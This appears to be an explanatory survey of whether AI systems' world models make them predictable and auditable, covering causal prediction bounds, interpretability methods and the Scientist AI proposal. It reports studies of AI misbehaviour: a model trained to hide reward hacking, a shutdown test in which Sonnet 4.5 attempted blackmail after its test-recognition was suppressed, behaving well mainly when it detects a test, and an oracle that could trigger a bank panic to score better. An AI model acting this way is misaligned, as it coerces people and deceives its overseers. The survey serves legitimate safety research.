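De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as a remedy. If a network has n inputs, there are 2ⁿ sets of inputs that might cause the expert's actions. They train a single network that can act on any of these sets, then find the right one either by trying sets out in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different sets lead to different actions.

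The problem is still common, according to *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to steer the network towards what matters. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a frequent form, the "copycat problem", in which the network learns to repeat its previous action. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to make coffee always sees the cup next to a bowl, so it learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

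These networks do not predict the consequences of their actions, so their mistake is about what caused the expert's behaviour. A system that acts on a causal model of its environment might be easier to predict, and there is now a precise answer to how much an observer could infer from watching it.

### What an observer can work out from behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a system acts as if it had a structural causal model and chose whatever that model predicts will give the highest average utility. The paper uses "belief" to mean any probability that follows from the model. It makes no claim about how the system works internally.

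The observer can see what the system decides in its training environment, what happens next and how much utility results, but cannot see the model. To connect the two, Bellot and colleagues assume that the system is *grounded*. This means that for every decision d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the variables, P_d gives their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d gives the probabilities according to the system's model. A grounded medical system, for example, knows exactly how often each treatment works among the patients it trained on. This is a reasonable assumption if the system learned by trial and error in that environment, but it does not cover any other environment.

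Then somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable, and the system knows about the change. Bellot and colleagues call the system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever model the system has among those that fit the evidence. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability could be very valuable for safety, because the decision the observer rules out may be the dangerous one.

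### One medical system, two possible models

In the main example, a system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to try to maximise the number of patients who recover. Blood pressure also matters, and for simplicity it is either 0 or 1. The patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody records, such as fitness.

The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover according to two different models if a second drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at 1. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second:

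| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovery in training (0 / 1) | First model, pressure fixed at 1 (0 / 1) | Second model, pressure fixed at 1 (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
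| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match the training data perfectly, so a system would behave the same way on that data with either one. When the second drug is introduced, the models still make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Their predictions differ for the other three types, who never had that blood pressure in the training data.

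With the first model, the system expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so it chooses treatment 1. With the second, it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it chooses treatment 0. The observer cannot tell from any amount of past behaviour which treatment the system will choose. In this example the first model is the true one, so a system with the second model would choose a treatment that helps only 20% of patients.

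### When an observer can rule out a decision

The observer can still put limits on the system's predictions. In training, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and all of them recovered with treatment 1. If the drug fixes everyone's pressure at 1, the system must therefore predict that treatment 1 will work for at least 40% of patients. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that pressure, so the prediction could be as high as 100%. By the same reasoning, its prediction for treatment 0 must be between 20% and 80%.

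The observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest possible value of treatment 1 is above the highest possible value of treatment 0. Here the lowest value of treatment 1 is 0.4 below the highest value of treatment 0 (0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4). Ruling out treatment 1 requires the reverse, but the lowest value of treatment 0 is 0.8 below the highest value of treatment 1 (0.2 − 1 = −0.8). The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment.

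The general theorem also allows the system to observe some context c, such as a patient's age. If somebody fixes the variables Z at the values z, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

m · p / (p + q) > (m′ · p′ + q′) / (p′ + q′).

Here p is the share of training cases after decision d that have context c and values z, m is the average utility in those cases, and q is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The letters with a prime are the same quantities after decision d*. The left side is the lowest possible expected utility of d, and the right side is the highest possible expected utility of d*. To get these bounds, the theorem assumes the lowest possible utility for the cases in q and the highest for those in q′. The medical example has no context, so both denominators equal 1.

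The "only if" part of the result is discouraging. Whenever the inequality fails, Bellot and colleagues can construct two models that both fit everything the observer has seen, but a different decision is better in each.

Past behaviour is much more useful for predicting what a system will do in a new condition if that condition was already common in training. Suppose treatment 1 still worked for everyone with a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure.

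These worst-case results cover every model that fits the data, however far-fetched. An observer with reason to think some models more likely than others could still make a good forecast, but without a guarantee.

### What makes prediction easier or harder

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under several other assumptions. The numbers below are lower bounds on the difference in expected recoveries according to the system's model, and a treatment can be ruled out only if the other treatment's advantage over it is certain to be positive:

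| What the observer can assume | Advantage of treatment 1, at least | Advantage of treatment 0, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |
| Blood pressure is fixed at 1 and the system is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the second row, but the system pursues a close substitute for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
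| 90 per cent of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

The first row shows the worst possible result, a difference of −1. If the system knows only that some mechanism has changed, it could assume almost anything about the change, so its past behaviour doesn't constrain its next decision at all. This is a serious limitation, because people who deploy a system in a new hospital or country often know that conditions are different without knowing exactly how.

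Data from the new setting help a little. In the last row, the observer and the system both know how common each blood pressure is among the new patients, who are older. This narrows one of the two bounds for patients with a blood pressure of 1, but not enough to rule out a treatment.

Evidence from several environments can also help. If someone is going to fix two variables, and the system has already learned what happens when one of them is fixed, fewer cases are left to guess about. Bellot and colleagues prove that extra environments never make the bounds worse.

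Knowing the causal structure can also narrow the bounds. In the medical example, prediction is difficult because hidden differences between patients affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. If the observer and the system both knew there were no such differences, they could assume that patients with a drug-induced blood pressure of 1 would do as well as those who had it naturally. Treatment 1 would then work for everyone and treatment 0 for half, so the observer could be certain the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a more modest version, in which a recorded variable accounts for the hidden factors.

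A system is harder to predict if it isn't perfectly rational. If it ignores small differences in utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when another decision is better by more than the amount the system ignores.

### Harm and fairness

People may also want to know whether a system believes its decision will hurt somebody. Bellot and colleagues count a treatment as harming a patient if the patient would have recovered with the alternative. Whether the patient would have recovered is a counterfactual question, since no patient receives both treatments.

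Behaviour gives a partial answer. In training, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. From these rates alone, an observer can conclude that, in the system's world model, treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The figure is 20% in both models in the table, because only type 3 patients recover with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

An observer can learn even less about fairness from a system's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair to a person if, according to the system's model, the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose the average outcome of a decision for one group is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can conclude only that, according to the model, belonging to the other group would have changed this average by somewhere between −0.7 and +0.3.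 This range has a width of 1 and includes zero whatever the system does, so an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that a decision is unfair in this sense, or that it is even close to fair.

Direct discrimination, a different definition, is the effect of changing a person's group while holding everything else fixed. The system's behaviour does constrain its beliefs about this effect, but the formulas leave a range at least 1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, and the range again always includes zero.

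### Getting hold of the model

Bellot and colleagues hope their results will help justify work on designing and inferring world models for safety. They make a strong case that watching a system in one environment is not enough to predict its behaviour in others. That does not show that a causal model would make the system predictable in practice, because somebody would first have to find out what the model is.

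Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an agent's decisions can reveal its causal model to an examiner who sees how the agent responds to every possible local change. This is consistent with Bellot and colleagues' result, which concerns an observer who sees only the training environment. But an examiner who could show the medical system some patients with artificially fixed blood pressure would see which treatment it chose, and wouldn't need to predict it. Extracting a model is useful when people can use the agent's choices in conditions they can test to predict its choices in conditions they can't, such as an emergency.

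*Inverse planning* works backwards from actions to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. According to *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the method is robust, but the computation it needs grows exponentially in environments with many agents. Neural networks that predict actions directly need less computation, but they often miss the causal structure of the behaviour and so generalise badly.

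One way to predict a system's behaviour is to ask it what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because the answers may not match the system's actions.

Prediction is easier when a system's model is accurate and people understand the same mechanisms, because they can use their own knowledge in place of the system's model. For example, an engineer can predict what a good autopilot will do when an engine fails without looking inside the autopilot. This is perhaps the best reason to expect better causal models to make systems more predictable. But it applies least to systems that understand something better than people do, which are the ones safety researchers worry about most.

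### Knowing the aims

The argument from causal models also requires the observer to know what the system is trying to achieve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that an agent's choice between two treatments can reveal its world model if we know its utility.

Otherwise the same choice has several explanations. A third harbourmaster might also keep the boats in after somebody pushes the needle down. She may think that moving the needle causes storms. Or she may know that the chance of a storm is 0.3, but regard losing a boat as three times as bad as the observer assumes. Sending the boats out would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 to her. On ordinary days she would behave like the other two.

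Designers can't always assume that a system has the aims they tried to give it. Some systems learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples, and causal confusion can affect this learning too. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after many comparisons. Bellot and colleagues' bounds can allow for a substitute aim, as in the table, but only if the observer knows how closely it tracked the intended one in training. Without that information, the bounds go back to −1.

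### Does the system act on its model?

Even if people knew a system's world model and its aims, they could predict its behaviour from them only if the system acted on them, and language models sometimes don't. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), researchers had the model Gemma2 27B use a standard formula for choosing between options while still learning about them. It did the calculation correctly in 89 per cent of cases but had trouble acting on the results, which the researchers call the "knowing-doing gap". Gemma2 is now an old model, so its failures may not be good evidence about current models.

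Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the question in more detail by having gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze, where it had to pick up a key to open a door. The model could see the whole maze at every step. The researchers used its activations to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action given those beliefs.

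The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three reported cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly identified the way as blocked when asked separately.

The wall examples are easier to interpret than the averages. The estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's actions without reasoning and 45 per cent with it. Guessing among the four directions would get 25 per cent right. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from errors in the estimated values. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

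They also found a way to predict actions without a causal model. When they interrupted the model's reasoning and made it choose at once, its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Someone monitoring the model could often have predicted its action well before it acted. But this gives only a few moments' warning, and it does not help anyone decide in advance whether the system is safe to deploy.

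Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and the likely results of social-science experiments. They used 500 cases in each domain and asked for 16 responses per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out responses.

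The method worked well for the most capable models. Its predictions put two randomly chosen cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate for ways of posing the decision, and for whole domains, that were not used to fit the method. Weaker models were much less consistent. So the assumption that a system acts on its beliefs may become more realistic as systems improve, and the results for gpt-oss-20b may be too pessimistic about the strongest systems.

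However, Smolin and Wilder tested beliefs about single yes-or-no facts, and many of their questions specified the payoffs. Such consistency doesn't show what a model would predict if somebody changed a mechanism. The medical system could be perfectly consistent with either of its two models, and the observer still wouldn't know which treatment it would choose once the second drug arrived.

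## Can a learned world model be audited?

Auditors could never tell which of the two models the medical system has by watching it treat patients, so they would have to examine its internals. They would first need to find the parts that represent blood pressure, treatment and recovery, and then work out how the system links these variables, in particular what it predicts for patients whose pressure the second drug raises. They would also need evidence that its choices depend on those links, because networks often contain information that they do not use.

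Richens and Everitt's procedure can recover the causal links from a system's choices alone, but only if auditors can test the system under every relevant change in conditions. The alternative is to look inside the network.

### Testing a causal model against a network

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal model correctly describes how a network computes its outputs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. The auditor proposes a causal model, says which activations correspond to each variable, and checks whether changing those activations has the effect the causal model predicts. The auditor usually changes them with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another.

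Suppose a network answers 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. An auditor suspects that it first computes the sum in brackets, S = 21, and that a certain group of activations encodes S. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on a different problem, (10 + 15) × 3 + 1, where S is 25 and the answer is 76. Save the group of activations.
2. Run the network on the original problem, but overwrite the group with the saved values.
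3. Compare the new answer with the causal model's prediction, which is 25 × 2 + 7 = 57.

If the network outputs 57, the group is acting as S. If it still outputs 49, the group has no effect on the answer. If it outputs 76, the group contained the finished answer to the other problem and not just the sum. The auditor repeats this for many pairs of problems and for each variable in the causal model. The share of correct predictions shows how well the causal model describes the network.

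In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a version of this test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as it classified whether a price lay between two bounds. They found that Alpaca behaved like a causal model with two yes-or-no variables.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They find a direction in the model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. Pushing the activations in that direction tends to make the model produce the word, immediately or later. They can use these directions to exchange one concept for another without running the model a second time.

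For example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the middle of the network. When the researchers swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

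The network seems to have used the animal to find the number, because exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" worked only because it already contained some of the answer "six".

A harder test was whether many later steps use the same representation. If they do, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together, and in this example it did. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the network handles small numbers differently or because the method found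 the wrong directions for them. These simple causal models are good enough to suggest what a network is doing, but not to certify it.

### Mappings that fit any network

Causal abstraction tests depend on how activations are mapped to variables, and a flexible enough mapping can make the test meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a simple grammatical task, even though those models could not do the task.

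This is possible because activations usually retain most of the input. An auditor's mapping, if complicated enough, can decode the arithmetic problem from them, calculate the sum S itself, and find activations that would make the network output 57, even though the network does not compute S.

Auditors usually allow only linear mappings, because these are too simple to do much calculation themselves. But a network may not store all its concepts linearly, so this restriction could miss real structure. Auditors can at least run the same procedure on a network with random weights, where it should fail. Gurnee and colleagues' method is less open to the objection that the mapping does the calculation, because it computes the directions in advance, without fitting them to a hypothesis about spiders or countries.

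### Reporters that say what people would believe

Auditors would often prefer to ask a question in plain language and get an answer based on the system's world model. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why this is hard and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's world model may well represent the theft, but the video it predicts looks normal.

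The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the system's activations and say whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases that people can label with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- One finds what the system represents about the diamond and translates it into an answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

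The honest reporter and the one that imitates a person's beliefs disagree only when the video would fool people, as with the thief's picture. The training data contain no correctly labelled cases of this kind, so training doesn't favour the honest reporter. Extra cameras and better-informed labellers help with this thief but not with one who can fool them too. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising complicated reporters. This could backfire, because translating the system's knowledge may be more complicated than imitating a person's beliefs if the system represents the world very differently from people.

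The same problem affects any probe trained on human labels. It did not affect the probes of Othello-GPT, because the researchers knew the true position of every disc.

Some experiments are more encouraging than this worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. These errors made the models' answers worse at separating true statements from false ones. Linear probes trained on text without "Bob" could still find the right answers when the name appeared. On a standard measure of separation, the best probes recovered 89 per cent of the loss, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those they were trained on. A network can therefore represent the right answer in a form that a probe can read, even when its output is wrong. However, the researchers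 already had all the right answers, which auditors would lack for a system whose knowledge exceeded their own.

### Concepts with no counterpart

A world model may also have no variable for a human concept, which leaves even an honest translator with no single variable to translate. A weather model that tracks pressure, temperature and wind at thousands of points, for example, need not have a variable for "storm". Every reasonable definition of a storm gives the same answer in calm weather or a hurricane. In less clear cases, the answer depends on which combination of numbers the translator happened to learn.

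Sometimes an auditor's question rests on a mistaken theory. An eighteenth-century chemist might have asked how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, was left in a lump of charcoal. A modern chemist knows far more about burning but could not give a true answer in grams, because phlogiston does not exist. If an AI system learns better theories than ours, our questions about it could rest on the same kind of mistake.

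Auditors may be able to learn some of a system's concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then got better at solving other positions based on the same concepts. This is much easier in chess than in most subjects, because a strong program can check whether a move is good.

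### The smallest model may be unreadable

Making a world model efficient can also make it hard to interpret. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers testers who build a simulated world to test an AI agent before release. Like a brain in a vat connected to a computer, the agent experiences only its own actions and their outcomes, so the testers can use any world model that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities. They would prefer a small one.

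Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. Their model instead tracks how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13², or 169, states. This smaller model is also easy to understand, because it describes what the robot could know about the deck. It is exact only until the robot has gone through the whole deck. After that the colours repeat, and an exact model has to remember their order, which can take several thousand states.

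Further compression can destroy this clarity. Suppose a dial puts a box into one of four conditions: the lamp and buzzer both work, only the lamp works, only the buzzer works, or neither works. The agent can test the lamp or the buzzer, but after either test the box goes back to "neither works". An ordinary model needs four states. A model that allows negative probabilities needs only three, because it can represent "only the buzzer works" as

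(both work) − (only the lamp works) + (neither works).

The chance that the lamp lights is then 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the chance that the buzzer sounds is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. Every prediction the agent could check is correct, including these two. But an auditor who looks for the box's condition will find that one condition has a probability of −1, which is impossible for any box.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a linear transformation can always reduce a redundant model of this generalised kind to one with fewer states and identical predictions. Ordinary models have no such guarantee. Merging states that behave identically can leave an ordinary model larger than necessary, and the researchers know of no general method for finding the smallest one. They also argue, but do not prove, that the trade-off for using generalised models is a loss of interpretability, because nobody can sample a sequence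 of states from negative probabilities, so there is no history of the simulated world to inspect.

The theorem does not show that trained networks use such codes. They might, because training rewards accurate predictions and does not favour states that people can read. But Adam Shai and colleagues found that small transformers trained on simple random processes represented the probabilities of each process's hidden states linearly. People can read this kind of representation, and the transformers learned it without being explicitly trained to make it readable.

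### Tracing an outcome back

Rosas and colleagues also describe models that testers can run backwards from a bad outcome to the events that preceded it. This would help an investigator find when an agent's situation became dangerous. The reconstruction is exact only if the previous state depends on the next state and the action between them, and not on the agent's other actions. In their example of a robot handling a deck of cards, this condition holds if the robot can only move cards between the top and the bottom, but not if it can also shuffle.

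When an exact reversal is impossible, testers can use Bayes' rule to infer the probable starting state from everything that happened afterwards. Suppose a shop's freezer breaks on 2 per cent of nights, and the fish spoils on 90 per cent of those nights and 5 per cent of others. If the fish has spoiled, the probability that the freezer broke is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 0.27. This helps an investigator, but establishing that the freezer was responsible also requires answering the counterfactual question of whether the fish would have spoiled anyway.

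### Words inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues' method reads a network in words that people already use, without any human labels. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the final layer, at the same place in the text and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for all t′ ≥ t.

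Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t. The network's matrix W_U turns its final activations into a score for each word. Applying W_U J_ℓ to an earlier layer's activations scores each word by how strongly those activations dispose the network to output it. Averaging over many texts is meant to find concepts the network could express in a suitable context, not just its next word.

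At any moment only about 25 of these word directions are noticeably active. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few of them the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 questions with a hidden step, the researchers built a separate representation of the hidden concept and split it into the part in the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part gave the predicted answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the J-space in later layers. An auditor could use an ordinary probe to read the larger part, outside the J-space, accurately and still learn little about what determines the answer.

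The J-space has much less influence on routine processing. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The lens did well on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. As the model began to answer ordinary questions, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and a simpler lens detected neither word in the model that had the goal. However, the researchers who tested the lens knew which words to look for and had a clean model for comparison, and an auditor of a new system might have neither advantage.

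In another case, Sonnet 4.5 took a standard test in which a model learns from emails that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails. When the researchers removed these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Some of its good behaviour had therefore depended on recognising the test, which auditors could not have learned from the original runs.

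The lens also has clear gaps. It covers only concepts that are single items in the network's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its lists make no sense to people. It provides some of the variables an auditor needs but few of the links between them. For example, a list containing "storm" and "needle" does not show which one the network represents as the cause. Practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, so a harmful habit might too. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to monitor a system.

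### Is it a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to a theory of how the brain makes information available for reasoning and speech. On this theory, many specialised processes work separately and unconsciously, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the neuroscientists who did most to develop the neural version of the theory, discuss the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited.

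The best support for the comparison is that the researchers chose these representations only because the network could put them into words, then found that it also used them for reasoning. Other parts of the network amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, which fits the idea of a broadcast.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by giving the network a blend of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The theory predicts this, but many systems that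 have to choose between two options would do the same.

The capacity of the two workspaces is harder to compare. People can hold perhaps three or four items in mind. The network's 25 active words often describe the same idea, and when it read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once. But a transformer can look up any earlier part of the text, so it has much less need to keep items active. It also lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. The theory predicts specialised neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with the rest of the network's processing.

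Global workspace theory is disputed even for brains. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which planned its experiments with supporters of the theory and of a rival, reported that it generally did not find the ignition the theory predicted when an image disappeared. "Workspace" is still a reasonable description of what the J-space does, but the resemblance gives auditors no extra reason to trust the lens. The intervention experiments do give them a reason, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the paper's findings on an openly available model.

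### Can anyone validate a large network?

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks such methods cannot succeed because large networks are inherently unreliable. Engineers trust a device, he argues, when they have a manageable theory of it and have tested that theory. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests but we have no theory of the table, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. He thinks a large network has the same problem, because the only complete theory of it is a list of billions of connection weights. Nobody could use this list to prove anything general, and more training only makes it more complicated.

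This goes too far in one respect. If the tests were a random sample of the problems that users will enter, a program that failed on more than 2.5 per cent of those problems would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 120. That conclusion needs no theory of the table. But it holds only while people use the program in the same way, so it doesn't cover distribution shift or somebody searching for inputs that cause failures. It also helps little with rare disasters, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

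A complicated device can have a simple theory, contrary to another of Worden's assumptions. A complete description of a gas would list the position and speed of every molecule, yet a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Worden's own example of a good theory, that steam locomotives stay on their rails, ignores nearly everything about how they work. Causal abstraction is a search for simple theories of this kind, and replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that some exist.

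Researchers can prove safety properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for networks with 300 units each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Nobody has done anything similar for a large language model, and a theory that is right 70 per cent of the time would not satisfy an aviation regulator. Worden is right that nobody can currently give a large network the kind of guarantee that engineers give a bridge, but he has not shown that such a guarantee is impossible.

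### Designs that are easier to audit

An explicit causal graph is the easiest kind of model to check, because experts can dispute a single arrow and engineers can correct it. This is why Worden wants world models made of ordinary software. But such a graph is hard to get. Methods that learn one from data still miss many real links, even when they have found the right variables. Writing a graph of a machine by hand is feasible, but it is much less so for human society, which Worden thinks a safe system's world model must also cover. Even with a perfect graph, auditors would learn little about a system whose decisions come from a separate network that does not use it.

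Dividing the world into objects is a compromise that can preserve most of a model's performance. Causal-JEPA, which does this, pushed blocks almost as successfully as the best model without objects and planned much faster. Auditors of such a model can see which object a prediction concerns, but they still have to work out what the numbers for that object mean. It is also not obvious how to divide smoke, water or a crowd into objects.

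Statements in language are the easiest to read, and Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would rely on them for its explanations. They can also be part of a system's reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on mathematical problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer immediately, which suggests that the written steps replaced some of the hidden reasoning. But writing out steps slows answers and loses anything that is hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of a room. A written explanation may also leave out the real reason for a decision.

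Training can also change what auditors see. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score on one test then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in its J-space. Removing those words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the words and the behaviour changed together. But a developer who trained a system until "fraud" stopped appearing in the lens might remove the word without stopping the fraud. Auditors would be wise to keep some of their tests out of training.

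## Would an AI that models the world but does not act be safer?

Training may give an AI system hidden goals, which auditors then search for. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how probable things are without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up scientific work, and developers could use it to check what other AI systems are about to do. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

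A causal world model can be used for bad goals as readily as good ones, so LawZero plans to build the model without the goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency in LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, as a combination of the actions available to a system, its preferences about the world, and its intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these makes a system much less dangerous. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, remove the preferences and restrict the actions. The overview compares the result to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way whoever is sleeping under the tree.

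### Earlier proposals for oracles

Safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways to control one. Much of this work was about how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals, for example by cutting it off from the internet. But an oracle is useless unless people can see its answers, and people act on those answers.

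An oracle could do damage this way even if its only goal was accuracy. Suppose it publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors stay fairly calm and the true probability is 0.3. If the figure is higher, they panic and the true probability is 0.95. Both 0.3 and 0.95 are accurate forecasts once they are public. But an oracle trained to minimise its squared error scores better by publishing 0.95 and causing the panic, because its expected error is then 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if it publishes 0.3.

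One proposed remedy is to erase a small random share of the oracle's answers before anyone reads them and score it only on those, so that it can't improve its score by influencing people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work on disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers. Their main aim is to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas earlier researchers tried to contain a system that already had them.

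### How the Scientist AI would work

People write text for their own purposes, and much of it is false. A language model that learns to continue such text learns to imitate both the purposes and the falsehoods. The first stage of the Scientist AI, called contextualization, therefore turns most sentences into records of who said them and when. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025. This also works for text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would mostly learn from these records about the people making the claims.

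Bengio and colleagues state the requirements this stage must meet but don't provide an algorithm for it. This is a serious gap, because whoever writes the algorithm has to decide which records count as facts, and a mistake could put a falsehood into the data as fact. The paper recommends checking data quality and withholding answers when in doubt.

The second stage is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and some context x and outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

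Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

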